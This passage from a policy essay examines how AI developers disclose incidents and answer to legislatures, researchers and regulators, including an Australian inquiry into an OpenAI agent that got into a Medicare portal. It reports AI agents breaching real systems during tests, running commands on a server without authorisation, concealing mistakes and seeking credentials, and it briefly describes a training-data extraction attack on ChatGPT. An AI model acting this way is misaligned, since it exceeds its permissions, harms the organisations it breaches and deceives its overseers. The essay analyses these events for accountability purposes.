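The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but much of the fall may come from changes in the measurement. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues adapted 36 others, wrote 55 new ones and deliberately made several harder. For example, they used to give a point for almost any clear description of a model's capabilities, but now require a list of the capabilities the developer specifically trained for.

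The set of companies also changed. The four scored for the first time got 14, 14, 26 and 32. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent fall.

Harder questions explain only part of the remaining difference, because the companies' scores changed by very different amounts. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while IBM and Writer improved. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, gave figures for its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. So some companies did become more secretive, although the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much.

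Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Companies that declined gave reasons such as being too busy or not considering themselves AI developers.

After the researchers showed companies their provisional results, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. This raised the average score by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. The index therefore measures a company's willingness to answer the researchers as well as the state of its published documents, and Wan and colleagues accept that scores largely reflect the effort companies make.

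The researchers check from outside whether a disclosure exists and is specific enough, without inspecting the company's records. A high score therefore does not mean that a company is safe or that its reports are true. A developer that disclosed a risk test in full would get the points whether the model passed or failed.

### How quickly companies reported the 2026 incidents

Incidents are a harder test of a company's reporting than system cards, because the company has to announce something it wishes had not happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

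According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, that review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access. The dates below for Anthropic's discovery come from Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and those for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
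| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April |
| When the company found that its models were responsible | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| When the company disclosed it | 21 July | 30 July |
| Who made it public first | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Anthropic |

Meta followed with a disclosure of its own in August, and Google in September.

Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review. It suspended its cybersecurity tests on the first day, had identified all three incidents by the second, told the organisations three days later and published its account three days after that. It also encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

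But the earliest incident had happened about three months before. Anthropic already had the records of the test runs and found the problem in a two-day search, so the delay came from not searching sooner. A reporting deadline does little to prevent this kind of delay. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so they never start for a company that doesn't read its records. The Act probably wouldn't have required a report anyway, since nobody was hurt.

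Nobody else was likely to report these incidents either. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, two of the three organisations had not noticed anything wrong. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face did notice, and went public four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were probably responsible. A company has a strong reason to explain itself when the injured party knows about an incident, but otherwise the public depends on the company's willingness to investigate its own conduct.

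The episode is also the best evidence in this area in favour of publication. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to carry out a review that no regulator had ordered, and the organisations that had not noticed the intrusions learned of them as a result. A confidential report to a state agency might not have had that effect unless the agency had passed on a warning.

A published count of incidents can be incomplete. Anthropic described its July account as its current understanding, and in September Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI's September disclosure covered six cases from the previous six months, in which models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, sought credentials they were not authorised to have, and uploaded files to the public internet. OpenAI decided which behaviour was "unexpected or concerning" enough to include. Readers can interpret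 Anthropic's six bad runs more easily because they know the company searched 141,006 runs, which makes the rate about one in 23,500. Six incidents would be reassuring only if the search had been thorough.

### What happened when factories reported their own pollution

The United States has required companies to report their toxic chemical releases for much longer. In 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. The law that created the inventory set no limits on the releases.

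Reported emissions fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999. Supporters of disclosure often cite this as proof that publication changes behaviour, and it could plausibly do so in two ways. A manager may not have known how much her factory was releasing until she had to add it up, and she would not want the factory to appear at the top of a list in the local newspaper.

A check in Houston found emissions four times as high as companies had reported. The law lets companies estimate their releases and doesn't require them to install monitors, so a report can be far off even if the company didn't lie.

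The Houston result does not refute the national trend. If companies had always reported a quarter of what they released, real emissions would also have fallen by 46 percent. But the trend is reliable only if the error stayed constant. If real emissions were a little over twice the reported figure in 1988 and four times the reported figure in 1999, they did not fall at all, even though the reported total fell by 46 percent. Data from one city cannot show which of these happened across the country, and neither can the inventory, which contains only what the companies reported.

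Reports of AI incidents have the same problem. If developers report half as many incidents next year, their models may have behaved better, or their staff may have searched fewer records. Checking the reports is also harder than it was in Houston. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the air outside a refinery, but an AI company's test records are on its own computers.

### What Canada's AI register omits

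Better forms might help, since a company that must fill in every box has less room to choose what to reveal. Canada tried something similar for its own government in November 2025, when it published its first federal AI register, a table of 409 AI systems in use or development at 42 institutions. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry in the register for *Bureaucratic Silences* to see how it represented the systems and the people who work with them. They found plenty of information about what the systems can do and how much time they save, but much less about how officials are trained to use them, how often the systems are wrong, or what an official may do when she disagrees with a system.

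The most striking example is Fuzzy Search, which Canada's border agency uses to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. According to its entry, it uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry has almost nothing on how officers treat the flags. Readers can't tell from the register whether a flag is one hint among many or whether officers have to search everyone who gets one. That is probably the most important fact about the system for a traveller whom an officer has pulled aside.

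Some systems may be missing from the register. Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process applications for visas and for study and work permits, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. The register has no entry under that name. Das and colleagues note that the department may have listed it under another, but an applicant who had read about Chinook would still not find it. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register, and a reader cannot tell which of the others use no AI and which have not reported it.

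The study's findings depend on the researchers' interpretation of short descriptions, and they did not calculate how consistently different readers would classify them. They also studied only documents, so the border agency may have excellent training and clear rules for its officers that the register omits. If so, its reporting is at fault rather than its conduct. The researchers' complaint is that nobody can tell from the register, and they describe such disclosure as "visibility without contestability".

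They propose treating a register as a place where scrutiny starts. A register that named an official to contact about each system would be more useful to the traveller, if the official had to reply. The same applies to a system card. SB 53 lists what a transparency report must contain, but nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter, such as how long Tamarind's testers gave the model for each task.

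### When people know that the record counts

The factories, the border agency and the AI developers all had to create records before anyone could publish them, and creating records may change what people do. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) examine this effect in *Accountability Capture*, using Philip Agre's idea of "capture". Agre argued in the 1990s that organisations have to rearrange work before computers can track it. Someone decides which parts of the work count, the organisation makes employees work in those units, and the employees then start to pay attention to the tracking as well as the work.

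Office attendance is one of their examples. When companies began counting employees' badge taps at the door, some employees came in, tapped and went home. Amazon then redefined a visit as at least two hours, so it had to measure departures too. The original record was accurate, since everyone on it had entered the building, but it no longer showed what managers wanted to know.

To see how common such effects are, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of the 58 who agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive, and some described colleagues who had become more careful. But 23 of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

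The researchers used an online survey platform to recruit respondents from many industries and 21 countries. Few, if any, would have worked on the most advanced AI models, and each reported an impression of colleagues. The survey shows that evasion happens in ordinary organisations, but not how often it happens at AI developers.

An AI developer's reports can become less informative in many ways without anyone falsifying anything. O'Neill had the same worry about head teachers' references. If a safety team knows that its written concerns will end up in a public risk report, some members will raise them in conversation instead. If a staff survey decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, the employees answering it know what consequences each answer would have for the company.

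Keeping fewer records would be a poor response, since Anthropic could not have found its three incidents without them. Records that a computer makes automatically, such as transcripts of test runs, are harder to slant than a manager's summary, and the time of each edit to a file is also useful. The final version of the altered data would have shown an auditor a company meeting its targets, but with the editing history she could have asked why so many figures changed the week before she arrived.

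## Questions from legislatures, researchers and the public

An auditor's job entitles her to ask an AI developer why its figures changed the week before her visit. Most people who want to question a developer have no such job, but they can persuade a legislator to ask, report a flaw they have found in a model, or comment when the company invites opinions on its rules. Anyone may learn the outcome of these efforts, but the three channels place very different obligations on the company.

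| Channel | Who may ask | Does the company owe an answer? | By when? | What can the exchange change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing | Members of the committee | Only if the committee can compel the witness | On the day, or later in writing | The law, and sometimes the company's practice |
| Letter from a legislator | Any legislator | No | The date in the letter, which does not bind the company | Whatever the company chooses to change |
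| Report of a flaw | Anyone who finds one | Rarely, unless the company has promised one | The company's own target, if it has one | The model, if the company fixes the flaw |
| Public consultation | Anyone, or a sample that the company selects | Not to individuals | The company's own timetable | The rule itself, if the company agrees |

### Hearings and letters

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask, among other things, whether it would keep a promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied within two weeks that the company had committed at least 20 percent to safety over several years. OpenAI was free to ignore the letter. If the senators found the reply vague, they could write again or try to persuade a committee to use its legal powers.

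A hearing is harder for a company to manage. Members of rival parties choose the questions and can follow up at once, and everyone in the room can see when a witness refuses to answer. Committees can usually compel witnesses who are in the country, but most leading AI companies have their headquarters in the United States, so committees elsewhere often have to rely on a company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

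Later questioners can also use an answer given in public. At a hearing in Sydney in October 2026, Kwon told Australian legislators that the share of computing power OpenAI used to improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models do what people intend, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). That sounds lower than 20 percent, though the two statements may be consistent because alignment is only one part of safety. A legislator who has both answers could ask Kwon to reconcile them.

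### Reporting a flaw

Suppose the security researcher gives up on writing to Tamarind and tests the public version of its model herself, for a full day instead of an hour. She finds that it can break into a company network. This finding is more useful than a question, but Tamarind's terms of service may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, so the company could close her account or threaten to sue. Tamarind also doesn't have to read what she sends.

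In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for two promises to protect researchers who test their systems, including by red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under a technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. Some companies already gave selected researchers special access, but they argued that this is a poor substitute because the company decides who gets in and can favour people it likes.

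A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed how these reports should be handled. Researchers would use a standard form, so that the company could reproduce the flaw and judge how urgent it was. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of problems. When OpenAI began paying people who find security bugs, in 2023, it excluded cases in which someone talked the model into producing harmful content, although safety frameworks are mostly about such failures. A shared body would also pass reports on to everyone affected, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's model.

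Software researchers already give companies a deadline by reporting a flaw privately, waiting about 90 days and then publishing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues followed this custom in 2023 after finding that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, would eventually print passages from its training data, some of which included people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* in late November. ChatGPT then began to refuse such requests. The custom works because researchers can publish whether or not the company replies, so they need protection from lawsuits.

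A duty to respond would go further by requiring the company to acknowledge a report within a few days, then state whether it agrees that the flaw exists and what it will do. The US government has imposed a similar duty on its civilian agencies since 2020. They must publish a policy for receiving reports of security flaws, promise not to take legal action against people who report in good faith, and set target times for replying.

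The best argument against such a duty is that companies could receive too many reports to answer properly. In early 2026, the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program used on a great many devices, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after people flooded the project with worthless ones written by AI. A company that had to answer every report in full could spend its time refuting bad ones while serious reports waited longer. That is a reason to limit the duty to acknowledging each report and giving a decision on it, but not to drop the duty, since AI developers can afford more people to read reports than a small software project can.

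Even a strong version of the duty would not help the security researcher with her original question. The one-hour limit is a weakness in Tamarind's reasons for releasing the model, not a flaw in the model itself, and a scheme for reporting defects gives her no way to challenge those reasons.

### Asking the public about the rules

Consultation comes closer to the reasons behind the rules, because people comment on the rules themselves. The most visible example is OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave when, for example, a user asks for a political opinion.

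*Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The judgements mostly agreed with the document. Where they differed, staff proposed amendments, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. OpenAI also released the data, so outsiders can check its interpretation of what people wanted.

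Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a research model to follow the resulting list. Roughly half of the public's list overlapped with the principles Anthropic's staff had written. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, which was to respect the rights of disabled people.

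Consultation has changed company rules, though only a little. It is reasonable to suspect that some of it is for show, and outsiders can't easily rule this out, because a company can run a survey after it has already made up its mind. Companies can best answer this suspicion by publishing each proposal with their decision and reasons. Readers can then see whether a company ever adopted a proposal that was inconvenient to it.

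The participants helped decide how a chatbot should talk to people, but had no say on how capable a model may become before the company stops training it, or on how much risk to the public is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on whether they commit to consulting anyone about acceptable risk, and eleven got zero. Anthropic did not show outsiders a draft before dropping its pledge to pause.

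Another objection is that the company selects the participants. A properly drawn sample of 1,000 can represent the public reasonably well, but the company also writes the questions, and people can't disagree with a rule they haven't seen. An independent body could choose both the participants and the questions, as a legislative committee already does for its own hearings. This makes the events in Australia a useful comparison.

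### An agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was using an internal agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

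The agent ran commands on the server through the portal's public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. The company did not notice the activity until it reviewed old training and evaluation runs, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

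| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team logs the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
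| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| By 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

OpenAI found the breach 55 days after it happened and took another 29 days to tell anyone. The notice was five paragraphs long and went to a public inbox, according to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks incidents involving AI agents. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

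That was the first of Bovens's three stages, in which the actor informs the forum. OpenAI began this stage itself, but late. On 29 September the company apologized and explained that it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account. It now thought it should have shared its preliminary findings.

#### The hearing

The second stage took place in Sydney on 6 October. Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach, with twelve members from both major parties and the independents. AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) that the committee had called the chief executives of both companies. Altman declined, and The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that Kwon, who came instead, would attract less coverage. A company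 can therefore choose who answers a committee's questions.

Members asked Kwon why the notice had come so late. He repeated the reason given in the published apology, that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and conceded that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". They also asked why nobody had gone straight to ministers. He gave an explanation that had not appeared in the apology, that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell. Kwon said this was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

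More importantly, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. He also said staff had tried to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", which means they had no settled rule on whom to notify or how soon. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the victims, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it.

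Kwon also said OpenAI would now notify people before it fully understood an incident. Staff would monitor models during training in real time, with an alarm if a model used the internet in a way it should not. The company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The week before the hearing, it had told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

That timing weakens the case for crediting the committee. OpenAI had already sped up its notices before Kwon appeared before the committee, so public anger, or the knowledge that a hearing was coming, probably did more than any question asked there. This fits Bovens's view that people who expect to answer for their conduct tend to change it beforehand.

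#### What has followed

The committee gave Albanese an early judgement in a letter on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and parliament to keep an inquiry into AI running. The Queenslander reported in *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) that the government had been accused of vetting the letter, and that a senator was worried about interference.

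On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own departments. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) gives the wording, which is softer than the headlines. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another is to explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Albanese also promised a new AI safety regulator, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. Possible duties include notifying the government quickly of incidents and publishing a safety framework.

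The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, came out later in November. The law firm Piper Alderman summarises it in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants clear deadlines for reporting incidents and a standing parliamentary committee on AI. It also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on the reports companies must make about possible unauthorised activity, though a regulator could still investigate independently. The recommendations are not binding until parliament legislates.

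OpenAI is unlikely to face any formal consequence for the June breach. The federal police told the inquiry in a written answer that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Ministers called the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate", while Albanese said the breach was minor in terms of personal privacy. He did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether it would have broken his proposed laws.

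In Bovens's terms, OpenAI explained itself to a specific forum, which questioned it and passed judgement. The consequences were the weakest element. Kwon had to apologise publicly, which Bovens would count as a consequence, and OpenAI now faces the prospect of stricter law. But OpenAI appeared voluntarily, and a company that cared less about selling its products in Australia might not have done so.

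### Could a published framework have given the same answers?

A framework could have supplied a rule, which Kwon could not. Suppose OpenAI had publicly promised that, within 48 hours of learning its models had entered a system, it would tell the system's owner. The committee could then have asked why the company took 29 days instead of two, a much more specific question than why it had not been quicker. Staff would also have had a rule to follow in August, when they were apparently working out their own standard.

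California's law would have done little to fill the gap, since the breach hurt nobody and would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the state government.

The rest of the answers came out because someone asked. They depended on what people had done, so no framework could have contained them. A company cannot publish in April its reasons for choosing an inbox in September, or admit in advance that the victim would probably never have noticed.

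The hearing shouldn't get all the credit either, because OpenAI had published the main reason for the delay a week earlier, without a committee asking. The committee had existed since August, but it could not have asked about the breach before OpenAI disclosed it.

Its members also had to take much of what the companies told them on trust. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing similar in Australia. The members had no way to verify OpenAI's claim or to check whether Anthropic's search was good enough for its result to be reassuring.

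They also lacked some of the documents. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages came out on 23 November, nearly seven weeks after Kwon had gone home, because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them. The messages included the date of 12 August and showed the government's own delays. Her request covered the government's files but not OpenAI's, so the public can now follow almost hour by hour what officials did with the email, but knows much less about the 29 days before OpenAI sent it.

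### Asking too late

Critics can reasonably complain that hearings come after the decision. No answer in Sydney could have kept the agent out of the portal. Accountability as Bovens defines it always has this drawback, because an actor can explain only what it has already done. The remedy is to keep hearings and add an earlier exchange, like the one trade officials have when they comment on each other's draft rules at the WTO.

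Questions about one decision can also affect the next. Australia has not yet passed its reporting law, but two leading developers publicly told the committee's hearing that they would accept one. That would make it awkward for either to oppose the bill in 2027, though they could still dispute its details.

Another complaint is that companies use hearings as advertising. The Point, a site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank, asked in the headline of *AI Select Committee* whether the inquiry was scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch". It had elements of both. Kwon, whose company's agent had just got through one website's protections, sensibly advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting theirs. But in the same session he admitted that the company had no settled standard, which is unusual in a sales pitch. A hearing gives a company a platform, and the hearing's value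 depends on whether members are prepared enough to interrupt.

### Who can act on the answer

Preparation takes people and time, and open channels most often fall short here. Tiago Peixoto, a specialist in citizen participation, made the general argument in *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability* (2013), a reply to an article by Harlan Yu and David Robinson. They had complained that governments could call themselves open by publishing harmless data such as bus timetables. Peixoto agreed, but thought that even politically important data would not produce accountability without two further conditions.

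Peixoto calls the first condition publicity. The information has to reach the people it concerns in a form they will notice, which usually requires a free press and readers who can use what they find. The second is political agency, meaning that those people have some way to reward or punish the officials responsible. Elections are the obvious way, but Peixoto also stresses forms of participation that let citizens influence a decision directly.

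He found that countries that had launched open data programmes did not always meet these conditions. A government can set up a data portal in a country without a free press or fair elections. He looked at how often the conditions were missing, but did not test what open data achieves without them. *Transparency Is Not Enough* (2010), by Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin, also compared countries and found that releasing information does little to reduce corruption where education, media circulation and free elections are weak.

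OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows the same problem on a small scale. It reached the right organisation and described the flaw accurately enough for staff to confirm it. Although Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, it checked that inbox only once a day, so almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the message. OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency's security team, but the agency took four more days to confirm the flaw and waited another week before contacting OpenAI.

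OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and some of them presumably have nobody whose job is to read such an email. Small organisations face the same shortage of staff when they want to ask questions. In 2024, participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft of the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. A charity with three employees has to set aside other work to respond in that time, whereas a large developer can assign a team of lawyers.

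Longer deadlines and funding for groups that take part would help, but most small organisations will never keep up with a dozen safety frameworks, several of which change more than once a year, and can't reasonably be expected to. They need someone to do it for them. At the October hearings, an association for the Australian recording industry objected to AI companies' use of its members' music. People whose data is held in a government portal have no such association. A standing committee with its own staff would probably do more for them than another invitation to comment, because it could keep asking questions after press coverage ended.

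## Confidential exchange with governments

Some regulators have staff who can keep questioning an AI developer after press coverage ends. These exchanges contain more technical detail than hearings do, because a developer will tell a government things about its tests and safeguards that it would not publish. For the same reason, outsiders see very little of them. The European Union and the United States have both set up such exchanges. The EU keeps the companies' answers confidential but publishes the rules that govern the exchange. The US government has kept most of its rules confidential as well.

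### What companies send to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfill those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act binds all of these companies whether or not they signed, but a company that hasn't signed must show in another way that it complies, and the Commission has said it may ask such companies for information more often.

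A signatory with a model in this group owes a series of documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold.
2. It sends its safety framework, without redactions, within five business days of confirming it, and does the same with every update.
3. It sends a model report, also without redactions, by the time it puts the model on the European market.
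4. It reports serious incidents, within two to fifteen days of learning of its model's involvement, depending on the kind of harm.

The model report contains much of the same information as a system card but explains the company's reasoning more fully. The company must justify in detail why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead.

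The public gets much less. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Each company first decides for itself what is necessary. At the end of 2025, METR listed Mistral as having no published framework, but the public would not necessarily know if Mistral had sent one to the AI Office.

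### From dialogue to demand

The exchange starts with the documents, and Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let the AI Office continue it. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first open what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the developer, but this step is optional and the Act contains little detail about how it works.

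A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it can require access to the model, including its source code. It may hold another structured dialogue first to learn how the company tests and safeguards the model.

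Suppose the AI Office reads Tamarind's model report and wonders, as the security researcher did, why the testers gave the model only one hour for each task. It can ask Tamarind informally, and Tamarind may send the log of a longer run. If Tamarind is evasive, the Commission can demand the log. If there is no log, the AI Office can run the model for a full day. The AI Office would then have an answer to the researcher's question, backed by a duty to give it, but nobody would have to share that answer with her.

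| Step | What the AI Office gets | What the rules let the public see |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The existence of the model | The model's name, on a list that the Commission must publish |
| Framework and updates | Full text | A summary, if necessary |
| Model report | Full text | A summary with high-level results, if necessary |
| Structured dialogue | Answers to its questions | Nothing |
| Request for information | Documents, by a deadline | Nothing |
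| Evaluation | Access to the model | Nothing |

The Commission can announce a request, but neither article requires it to name the company, publish the questions or say whether the replies satisfied it. Outsiders can learn what the Commission asked, and judge whether the questions were good, only if the Commission or the company discloses them. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the first binding requests date from that month.

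The AI Office is itself accountable to others. Members of the European Parliament can question the Commission, and any EU resident can ask for its documents. But the Commission can refuse a request if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Members of Parliament are also unlikely to ask about a dialogue if they don't know it took place.

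### The American testing framework

The United States has no comparable law, but on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level. The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

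By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary published by Mondaq, reports that an earlier plan had a 90-day review. It also warns that developers who stay out may attract suspicion, which could make the review close to compulsory in practice.

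The American design is better than the European one in one respect. American officials can see a model while the company can still fix it, whereas the AI Office may not receive a model report until launch day. But the American review covers only cyber capabilities and leaves out biological weapons, which take up much of the companies' own frameworks.

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft in late July, and that an official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies. Officials briefed a selected group on 4 August. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*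 (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller companies and those that release their models openly were generally left out.

The reviews went ahead. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* quotes Sam Altman calling the review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive". The public knows about that review because Altman mentioned it. Neither the companies nor the government has to disclose who took part or what officials found.

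### Objections and a lawsuit

Five Democratic senators objected in early August, asking which standards and legal powers the administration was using. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". On 9 September, 28 organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for less regulation, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some passages, but said it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked in October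 how much the industry had influenced the text.

The White House gave hardly any public explanation and did not respond to CBS News' repeated requests for comment. Its reasons emerged only because Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over the limits of executive power, had a legal right to an answer. The group requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September.

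On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the reply, which Protect Democracy has posted. The government withheld one record, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and the government's internal deliberations.

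The first of these is hard to reconcile with the report that the framework was unclassified. That report may have been wrong. Alternatively, some passages may be classified, but the government could then normally release the rest, and it says that no part can be separated. The third usually covers advice that officials give before a decision, so it suits a draft better than a framework that the administration calls final. A judge may disagree. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

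FOIA litigation requires the government to list each record it withholds and give a reason, so the lawsuit revealed the framework's title, date and length. This is limited information, but three months of letters had produced less.

### Why a government might keep the exchange private

The best argument for confidentiality is that some of the information is dangerous. A thorough report on a model's cyber skills would describe which systems it broke into and how. The order is meant to let defenders repair their software before a model is widely available, and publishing the results early would help attackers exploit the flaws first. Publishing a biology evaluation that explains where a safeguard failed carries the same risk.

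Companies also have legitimate trade secrets. If every answer to the AI Office became public, a rival could learn a good deal about how a company trains its models, and the company's lawyers would advise it to say as little as the law allows. Confidentiality removes that reason to withhold information.

Confidential exchange should also make people more candid, because it frees them from the publicity pressures that worried O'Neill and Nguyen. An engineer can tell an NSA specialist about a doubt she could not express as a test score.

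Private exchange removes the audience, but a company still has something to lose by being honest. A company talking to the AI Office knows that the Commission can fine it, and one talking to the White House knows that officials can harm its business in other ways. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recounts how the government used an export-control order in the summer of 2026 to shut down Anthropic's most capable models for nineteen days. An engineer with doubts about a model might reasonably keep quiet in front of officials with that power.

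### Capture, favouritism and unverifiable judgements
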